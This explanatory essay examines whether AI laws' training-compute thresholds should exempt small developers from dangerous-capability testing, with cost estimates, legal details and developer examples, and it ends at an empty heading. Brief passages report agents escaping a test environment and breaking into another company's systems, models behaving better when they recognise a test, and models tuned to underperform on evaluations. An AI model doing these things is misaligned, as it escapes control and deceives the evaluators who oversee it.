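# Compute thresholds as an exemption for small AI developers from capability testing

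## How a training-compute threshold excuses a model from testing

A compute threshold is a cut-off in AI law based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers of models above the cut-off have safety duties that developers of models below it do not. These duties can include capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. President Biden introduced the first rule of this kind in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

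Much of the appeal of a compute threshold comes from which developers it exempts. Defenders say that startups, university groups and developers who give their models away could not afford testing that a company like Google easily could, and that their models are too weak to need it. Critics answer that small, specialized or efficiently trained models can be dangerous too, or that the threshold subjects the wrong firms to testing.

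### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, checks how well the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

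Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers quote a chip's speed, in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers have used. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so running one for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Developers of large models run thousands of chips for weeks or months.

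For the standard kind of language model there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards to make a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models give the same formula (with P in place of N) as an approximation for some "dense" models, meaning ones that use every parameter on every token.

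Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model's training compute is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 6% of California's threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would put it over the EU threshold. A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reached. Using the Commission's figures for an Nvidia H100 (989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), training this model would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or ten and a half weeks on 2,000 chips.

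For the 10^25 line, the European Commission wants developers to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

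Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the compute used in pre-training, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so re-measuring every version would bring in many new firms. They acknowledge that such improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would account for these gains when setting the threshold and testing the model, but not when counting compute.

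### The lines in late 2026

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Developers above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted the same threshold, effective January 1, 2027. All three states require developers to publish their safety protocols, with risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents, according to KPMG. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits.

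The state laws therefore regulate testing less directly than the EU's does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The states also exempt developers by revenue. California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois now follow California's wording. A startup below the revenue threshold would escape most of the state duties even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

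### From compute to tests, and from tests to restrictions

Defenders of thresholds mostly want to use the compute figure as an initial filter to select which models to test, not to decide what a developer may do with a model.

In Heim and Koessler's version, the developer estimates the compute before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer can train and release the model without any capability evaluation. If it is above the threshold, the developer notifies the regulator and immediately takes a few precautions, such as protecting the trained parameters against theft. The model is then tested, and its risks are assessed more broadly. Restrictions depend on the test results. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon calls for strong safeguards, and perhaps for holding back its release. If a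 model shows no such capability, its developer can drop the precautions that proved unnecessary.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, proposed a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below what people then expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for the ability to help with biological and cyber attacks, and for more speculative dangers such as a model copying itself. If the tests found nothing dangerous in that generation, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The proposal relied on models arriving in generations. By the essay's account, GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had all used similar amounts of compute and were about equally capable.

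Compute comes first and tests second because compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to any particular model's dangers, while tests are harder to run but more informative. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome, final ones should wait for a better measure. They point to precedents outside AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and goes further only if they do. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

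"Safe harbor", in this debate, means the freedom from testing duties that a developer has because its model falls below the line. (The phrase also has a separate use in AI policy, for legal protection that would let independent researchers probe AI systems for flaws without fear of a lawsuit or a ban from the service.)

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below the compute threshold, provided its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can also avoid that classification by showing that its model is less capable than those. Some lighter duties start at a much lower threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the EU's basic rules can apply to general-purpose models above 10^23 FLOP. The developer of the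 70-billion-parameter model described above would be free of the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission decided otherwise, but probably not of the Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

### Why compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute as the measure. They start from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its loss, which is the size of its prediction errors. More compute brings lower loss, which tends to bring better performance on real tasks. People who misuse a more capable model can do more damage with it. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures do more harm.

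Heim and Koessler consider all three links in this chain loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Capabilities sometimes jump, or seem to, while loss falls smoothly. How much harm a capability does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. If a new way of building AI displaced the current one, the link between compute and danger might weaken or disappear, though they expect any such change to be gradual.

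Their other arguments are practical. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before spending any money on the run. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or training data. The threshold is also hard to cheat, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model, whereas a model can be tuned to score lower on a particular test and still keep most of its abilities. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary progress that regulators have to keep up with by revising the threshold.

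Other measures are available later than training compute or cost more. Capability evaluations track danger more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The number of users is unknown until after release, which Transformer says is too late for dangers that regulators want to catch in advance.

Training a model with more compute also costs more money. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in computing and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. They describe their assumed rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 as rather optimistic, and the figures exclude salaries and all costs beyond the final run. A threshold set at the right level should therefore apply only to developers who can afford such runs.

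### The argument for the exemption

The case for sparing small developers has five premises.

1. Capability evaluations are costly, and the cost weighs most on small developers.
2. Training compute tracks the size of the developer, so a compute threshold puts the cost on those who can bear it.
3. Models below the threshold are unlikely to have severe dangerous capabilities.
4. The alternative to a threshold is to test every new model.
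5. Testing every new model would entrench large firms, because few others could afford to comply.

The conclusion is that the law should excuse models below the threshold from capability evaluation. All five premises appear in Transformer's essay. Heim and Koessler argue for the second and third premises and give some support to the first, and so does the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

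Transformer describes capability evaluations as expensive and time-consuming but gives no price. The three sources differ slightly on whom the exemption is for. Transformer's concern is for startups, Heim and Koessler add small businesses and academic researchers, and the Institute's article adds researchers working alone.

Compute is linked to a developer's size because training with more of it costs more. Transformer expected that if the threshold slowly rose, only a handful of the largest developers would ever have to comply, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years for AI chips, so a fixed threshold will gradually reach smaller firms.

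The safety argument rests on the third premise, that new dangers will show up first in the largest models. Transformer limits this premise to "anticipated" risks, meaning dangers from capabilities that models did not have in 2024 but might soon acquire. It expected this pattern because the most capable language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, and the leading companies were still scaling up. Singer and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, so some of these risks are no longer hypothetical. Transformer explicitly sets aside the question of what to do once such capabilities spread to smaller models. It also leaves out harms such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery, for which it thinks compute is a poor guide. Specialized models may need separate thresholds, and Biden's order did set a lower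 one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The fourth premise responds to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold, and asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks, whatever its cost or compute. Transformer argues that nobody knows a model's actual risks until someone has tested it, so regulating by actual risk without some kind of filter means evaluating every model. The essay grants that this would catch some dangerous models that a compute filter misses, but says it would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. It also mentions a wider trigger, from versions of SB 1047, that would add models above a certain training cost, or models about as capable as those at the compute threshold. It calls this "a bit of a fudge" but worth having if training compute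 becomes a weaker guide to capability, as OpenAI's o1 reasoning model had led some people to expect.

If every new model needs an evaluation and only the largest companies can pay for one, the rule would be, in Transformer's words, "a death knell for many startups", and the companies that already dominate the market would face fewer rivals.

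## What testing for dangerous capabilities costs developers of different sizes

The case for the exemption rests on the premise that capability evaluations are expensive and burden small developers most. Prices that researchers and auditors published in 2026 range from a few dollars for running an automated test on a cheap model to several million dollars a year for outside auditors with continuous access to a company. The burden on a small developer therefore depends mostly on which tests the law requires.

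### Question sets and agent tasks

The simplest evaluations are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A program sends each question to the model and marks the reply, so running the test costs little more than using the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives prices for HELM, a collection of 42 general tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Testing one model through a paid online service cost between $85 and $10,926. Other researchers later found they could rank models in nearly the same order with a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the compute. HELM does not test for dangerous capabilities, but a model needs no more compute to answer a question about viruses than one about history.

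Writing good test questions costs far more than running them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A small developer pays none of this if the tests' creators share their questions. The software for running such tests is often free too. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists several programs, including Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

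Agent tasks cost more. The model gets tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and works towards it over many steps. The price depends on how many tokens the model uses, what each token costs, what software connects the model to its tools, and how often the tester repeats the task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks. That averages about $4,400 per model, but costs varied widely. One pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

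Testers have found fewer ways to cut the cost of agent tasks. The Hugging Face article reports reductions of only 2 to 3.5 times, because each task is long and results vary between attempts. On one customer-service test, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

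The computing needed to test a model's hacking ability can cost just a few hundred dollars. AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of them in its best run, using 100 million tokens. That run took about 10 hours and cost about $80, according to AISI figures quoted in the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026). AISI gave several models an average of five runs each at this token budget, which would cost about $400 per model at the same price.

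A larger set of hacking tasks would cost more, but still not a great deal. Suppose a developer tests its model on 78 short security tasks, as many as AISI used in one recent analysis, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The tests would use at most 19.5 billion tokens, which would cost $15,600 at the price of the Opus run. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Claude Mythos Preview, which would bring the total to $78,000. A small developer testing its own small model would probably pay less than either amount. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who build the practice networks, fix the software and review what the model did.

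### Red-teaming and controlled trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to help with something harmful in any way they can think of, and judge whether the help would be really useful to an attacker. The cost is mostly their time. The most recent available daily rate is from 2023, when The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, estimated what the AI Act would cost developers. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* assumed $3,000 per expert. The EU now tells developers of the largest models to assess four kinds of danger: biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. At that rate, one expert on each for 20 working days would cost $240,000.

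Controlled trials test whether a model lets people do something dangerous that they could not do without it, an effect researchers call "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave some access to leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted basic laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI seemed to help with individual steps but made no significant difference to success across the three core tasks together.

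The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, whose researcher helped run it. Most of the cost is fixed, because giving participants another model once they are in the laboratory adds little. A trial is therefore very expensive for a developer with one model but fairly cheap for a group of developers who share it.

Some smaller trials need no laboratory. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 people without a science background, who answered biology questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical training, who did coding and agent tasks. Access to AI helped these novices substantially. The laboratory trial had a different result, so the cheaper kind may not be an adequate substitute. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*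 (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests one reason for the difference is that untrained people in a biology laboratory often lack skill rather than knowledge, and a test on a computer measures mainly knowledge.

### Hiring outside evaluators

An outside evaluation can include any of these tests. Its price depends on how much the evaluators check for themselves instead of trusting the company.

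*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, gives rough cost estimates for four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months and largely trusts the company's account of itself. At the next level, which costs $1 million or more, auditors spend months reproducing the company's own evaluations and checking that it followed its procedures. The two highest levels involve continuous access and specialized technical checks, and could cost several million dollars a year. The proposal attaches "very high uncertainty" to all of these figures. It recommends the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI and does not discuss requiring it of small developers.

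Staff time is another measure of the burden. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot in which two outside auditors would work full-time for three months. They would spend about 1,000 hours on it, and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time needed to set up access and train the auditors.

An outside investigation can also be much smaller. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed with the company beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved. Many startups could afford eighteen researcher-days, but in that time the researchers answered only a short list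 of questions about one incident.

### A 2023 estimate of the whole bill

In December 2023, as negotiations over the AI Act were ending, The Future Society tried to estimate a single figure for the cost of compliance. It used Article 28b, a version of the rules that the European Parliament had proposed that June, because it was the strictest text still under discussion. It based its figures on public information, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organizations, and compliance costs in industries such as cars and medical devices.

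| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total compliance cost | Total investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

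For the internal evaluation of a model at 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed five full-time staff for three months. Two were researchers or red-teamers paid €424,906 a year each, the highest salary it could find in Anthropic's job advertisements, and three were operations or legal staff paid €200,000 each. It assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

The Future Society's estimate for the external evaluation included 10 expert-days over one month, €30,000 in fees, and the time of the developer's own staff who assisted. It added 10% for the chance that a model would fail and need a second evaluation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90% chance of having to repeat it. The cost of documentation and quality management was the same for every model. It came from a 2021 European Commission estimate and was mostly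 for running a quality management system.

Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the cost of compliance rises by a factor of about 1.7, while the investment rises by a factor of about 33. This is the pattern defenders of the exemption have in mind, since a developer using a hundredth of the training compute still pays well over half as much to comply. The Future Society nevertheless considered a compliance cost of 1.34% of the investment negligible, and recommended strict binding requirements for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards.

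The Future Society's conclusion depends on the size of the investment, and especially on its assumption that every developer spends €41.4 million a year on staff, whatever the size of its model. That figure is half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. The assumption hardly matters at 10^26 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP staff make up 68% of the total investment. €41.4 million was a defensible guess in 2023, when The Future Society counted only six companies with models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but it is a poor estimate for a startup or a university group.

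For a hypothetical developer with a total budget of €5 million for a model of 10^24 FLOP, the same €0.82 million compliance cost would be about 16% of the budget. The Future Society counts compliance as part of the total investment, which would make the share about 14%. For a €20 million project, the cost would be about 4% of the budget.

A developer that rents chips could spend more on complying with Article 28b than on the computing for its final training run. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $0.7 million. The Future Society instead assumed that developers buy their chips, which puts the chips alone at €13.5 million for a model of this size.

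Some of The Future Society's assumptions overstate the cost for a small European firm. It says San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times those in the EU. Halving the cost of the internal evaluation brings the total down to about €0.64 million, which is still 13% of a €5 million project. Other assumptions understate the cost. The five staff are in addition to the red-teaming that The Future Society says all the affected companies already did, so a startup with no red team would also have to pay for red-teaming. The €101,162 for external evaluation assumes a mature market in which such work has become routine, like a product inspection. If external evaluation instead cost the $300,000 to $600,000 that *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, the total would be roughly €1.0 to €1.3 million, or 20% to 26% of the €5 million budget.

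### What the EU came to ask for

Article 28b never became law. The final AI Act left the details of testing to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it is complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with dangerous capabilities, applies to models in the systemic-risk class, usually those above 10^25 FLOP.

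Developers who sign the Code must assess the model for all four kinds of danger. They must use the best available methods to draw out what it can do, and try at least as hard as people who might misuse it. Their evaluators need suitable qualifications, enough time and computing power, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. CSET, a technology policy group at Georgetown University, gives question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of evaluations developers might run.

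The Future Society's figures cover some of this fairly well. At 10^25 FLOP, it assumes five people working for four months, which would let the team spend 20 working days on each of the four dangers. Its allowance for outside evaluation looks small by comparison, since ten expert-days would leave only two and a half for each danger.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of several measures in the Code, including computing for tests, protecting the model against theft, monitoring its use after release, and reporting serious incidents. It doesn't cover anything like the Active Site trial either, which cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated total compliance cost for a model at 10^26 FLOP. The Code doesn't require every developer to run a laboratory trial, and an established company may already do much of the rest. But CSET judged that the Code goes far beyond what companies were doing in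 2025, and cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Future Society called its estimate an upper bound, but that no longer seems safe to assume for the cost of complying with the Code.

The Code was not written with small developers in mind, either. The experts who led its drafting write that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Small firms may get simpler ways of complying, and can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Still, the full Code is probably close to the most that a law would require of any developer, and a duty that covered every model could require much less (see the section on lighter duties below).

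### Costs that money does not capture

Even a developer with money may not find anyone to do the testing. METR says the main barrier to more trials like Active Site's is a shortage of skilled staff, above all people who can organize a complicated study, and considers the $1.9 million a lesser problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says the organization is investing heavily in hiring. The companies METR lists as past partners in its risk assessments are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside assessment as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

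Small developers would have to wait for the same outside evaluators as large ones. A team that spends four weeks on each model can test about a dozen models a year, so a rule covering thousands of models would need either hundreds of such teams or much shorter tests. The Code already allows for a shortage of evaluators, even though it was written for just 5 to 15 companies. If a developer looks early for qualified outside evaluators, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and finds none, it can go without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

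Testing also takes time. METR says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. The 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section would take about ten and a half weeks to train on 2,000 chips, so the Code's 20 working days (four weeks) of testing would add nearly 40% to a smaller developer's schedule, unless it could do some of the testing on unfinished versions. A large company can keep selling its existing models in the meantime, while a startup may have nothing else to sell.

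Vanschoren argues that testing also requires experts to design and carry out the tests, with biologists for biological weapons and security specialists for cyberattacks. A company that makes a model for drafting contracts would need a virologist only for this testing. The Code's suggested qualifications for testers include a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having designed a published and widely used evaluation.

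Developers also need expertise to interpret the results. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who instructs 100 copies of a model to plan a nuclear fusion device and order the parts. Six succeed, and the rest make mistakes or get stuck. The article argues that even large laboratories have no agreed answer on whether such a result is a reason to stop training. A small developer would have fewer people to help it decide.

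### How far cheap tests can go

One could object that a small developer doesn't need most of this. It could download free software, run a few question sets and agent tasks, and get results within days for perhaps a few thousand dollars. If a law required only that, nearly all companies able to train a language model could afford it.

The usual reply is that cheap tests become less informative as models improve. A low score on a biology exam is good evidence that a model can't help much with a biological weapon, but a high score is much harder to interpret because a model may answer textbook questions correctly and still be of little use in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, and METR says that biology question sets alone are no longer enough to rule out danger from leading models. Its researcher therefore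 wants laboratory trials about twice a year to check what scores on the cheaper tests mean.

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on an agent task, partly to save money, but a low limit can lead them to badly underestimate the model. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models could usually complete security tasks that take humans about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. On the longer simulated attacks in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

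Models also often recognize a test and behave better during it, according to METR. METR's newest set of long tasks is nearly too easy for the best models. In the recorded talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier thinks that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

But this evidence all concerns the most capable models, and the exemption is for developers whose models are supposed to be weaker. Cheap tests still work for a weak model. If it fails the virology exam, its developer has learned most of what matters. AISI found that older models gained less from larger token limits, so a test with a modest limit misses less of what they can do. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has also been falling, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year in the data Cottier describes. A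 small developer whose model matches last year's leaders can therefore repeat last year's agent tests for much less than they first cost.

The cost of a useful evaluation therefore depends more on how capable the model is than on how large its developer is. If models below the compute threshold are weak, as the exemption's defenders believe, most of them could be cleared cheaply, and exempting them saves their developers little. The exemption saves the most money for small developers whose models do well on the cheap tests and would then need expert testing, but these are the models regulators have most reason to worry about. The cheap tests must also cover the specific fields of concern. Vanschoren warns that a model with middling general scores can still be dangerous in a particular field, and a general exam would not reveal it.

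## Whether training compute separates small developers from large ones

A compute threshold applies to models, but the case for the exemption is about developers, so it depends on the premise that training compute separates small developers from large ones. Larger training runs cost more, so a model above the threshold should come from an organization that can afford to test it, while a model below it may come from one that can't. Many developers fit this pattern. The main exceptions are well-funded startups, which can train very large models with a few dozen staff, and large companies, which train many small models alongside their large ones.

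### Developer size against training compute

The table gives a real model for each combination, using the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| | Below 10^25 FLOP | At or above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer | Apertus 70B, from Swiss public universities (about 6.3 × 10^24) | Inflection-2, from a startup of about 70 people (about 10^25) |
| Large developer | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba (about 3.5 × 10^24) | Gemini Ultra, from Google (about 5 × 10^25) |

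Google and the Swiss universities both fit the premise that training compute separates small developers from large ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest training run of 2023. The Swiss universities' Apertus, released in September 2025, matches the 70-billion-parameter example in the first section in size and training data, which puts it at 63% of the EU threshold.

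Inflection AI had very few employees, but it raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and, by its own account, trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP, right at the threshold. The Future Society estimates that compliance at that scale costs about €1 million in total, less than a thousandth of that funding round. Inflection could have paid this, though it might still have struggled to find a virologist or to spare a month for testing.

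A compute threshold can also exempt a large developer. Alibaba built QwQ-32B from a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP before any reinforcement learning. Alibaba could afford every test described in the previous section, but the threshold would exempt it from all of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, named QwQ-32B among its examples of the most capable models of March 2025. A defender of the exemption could argue that small models are weak whoever trains them, but that was not obviously true of QwQ-32B.

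Spending on training is nevertheless very concentrated, which supports the premise that training compute separates small developers from large ones. In the data that Kumar and Manning use, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for 90% of training compute in 2023, while models at least a hundred times smaller accounted for about 1%. Anyone training near the top was therefore spending far more than the typical developer. But a developer that trains a small model isn't necessarily small, since a company can spend heavily on one model and very little on the next.

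### Startups

Many startups download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify, and train it further on their own data instead of training a language model from scratch. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in July 2026 that two American companies, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

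This further training usually uses little compute compared with the original run, though companies that do a lot of reinforcement learning now add more than the roughly 1% that was typical in 2024. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A startup that adds 20% therefore has none of the EU's testing duties, even if the original model is above the threshold.

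Startups that train their own large models are in a different position, and investors have made the fullest case for them. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that compute thresholds will often fail to exempt the small firms that legislators mean to spare. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm whose investments include Mistral and Thinking Machines, so it stands to gain from lighter rules for startups.

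Appenzeller and Perault mainly argue that spending on training is a poor sign of a company's size. In most industries, only a big firm can pay for an expensive project, but AI investors give large sums to small teams because a team needs that money to compete at all. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in gathering data, writing software, experiments and failed attempts. A startup that has paid for all this may have a very large model and little money left.

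Most of Appenzeller and Perault's examples concern thresholds set in dollars, which require a regulator to decide whose spending to count. DeepSeek made one of its small models by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that this last step probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A small developer could therefore fall above or below a $100 million threshold depending on which costs the regulator counted.

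A threshold in FLOP avoids much of this difficulty if the law specifies what to count. The EU's counting rules already settle the case of distillation, and its one-third rule deals with most fine-tuning. Appenzeller and Perault imagine a Developer A that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost Developer B $40 million to pre-train. If compute were proportional to spending, Developer A would have added a quarter of the original's compute, which is below one-third, and would have no obligations. In practice it would have added less, because much of a fine-tuning budget pays people to write and grade examples.

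Appenzeller and Perault argue that compute thresholds in particular become outdated quickly. They cite a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model above 1 billion parameters, a limit that would now cover almost every developer with a commercially viable product. The example is weaker than it looks because it counts parameters instead of FLOP, and because the limit was already far below the frontier when Pause AI proposed it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. But a threshold set at the frontier will also end up well below it if it isn't raised, and Appenzeller and Perault doubt that regulators can raise it fast enough. They would prefer thresholds based on revenue.

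This argument is mostly about the startups with the weakest claim to exemption. A company that rents chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP needs millions of dollars for the final run alone, and perhaps ten times as much for the whole project if the 90% estimate is right. It is small only in its number of employees and customers. Its stronger objection is about delay and scarce experts, which a regulator could address by reserving evaluators for small firms while still requiring the tests.

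### Universities

Academic projects typically use very little compute. In early 2025, a group led from Stanford made a reasoning model called s1 by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 worked examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed the European Commission assumes for that chip, the group used about 10^19 FLOP, or a millionth of the EU threshold.

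Universities have a good claim to exemption at this scale. They don't sell their models, and research grants rarely include money for a compliance team. They also train many models to compare them. If a rule covered every new model, a study of how 50 small models learn arithmetic would need 50 evaluations, even though hardly anyone outside the laboratory would use the models.

Apertus is the harder case. ETH Zurich and EPFL trained it on a national supercomputer with about 4,000 chips, using compute within a factor of two of the EU's threshold. A developer at that scale is closer to a public infrastructure project than to a professor with a grant, and the government that paid for the chips could also pay for testing. Unlike a startup, a large university already employs virologists and security researchers, so some of the experts the previous section described as scarce work on the same campus.

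A university that publishes its model's weights, as the Swiss developers did, also gives up control over who uses the model. Its claim to an exemption then depends on how the law should treat open-weight models in general.

### Open-weight developers

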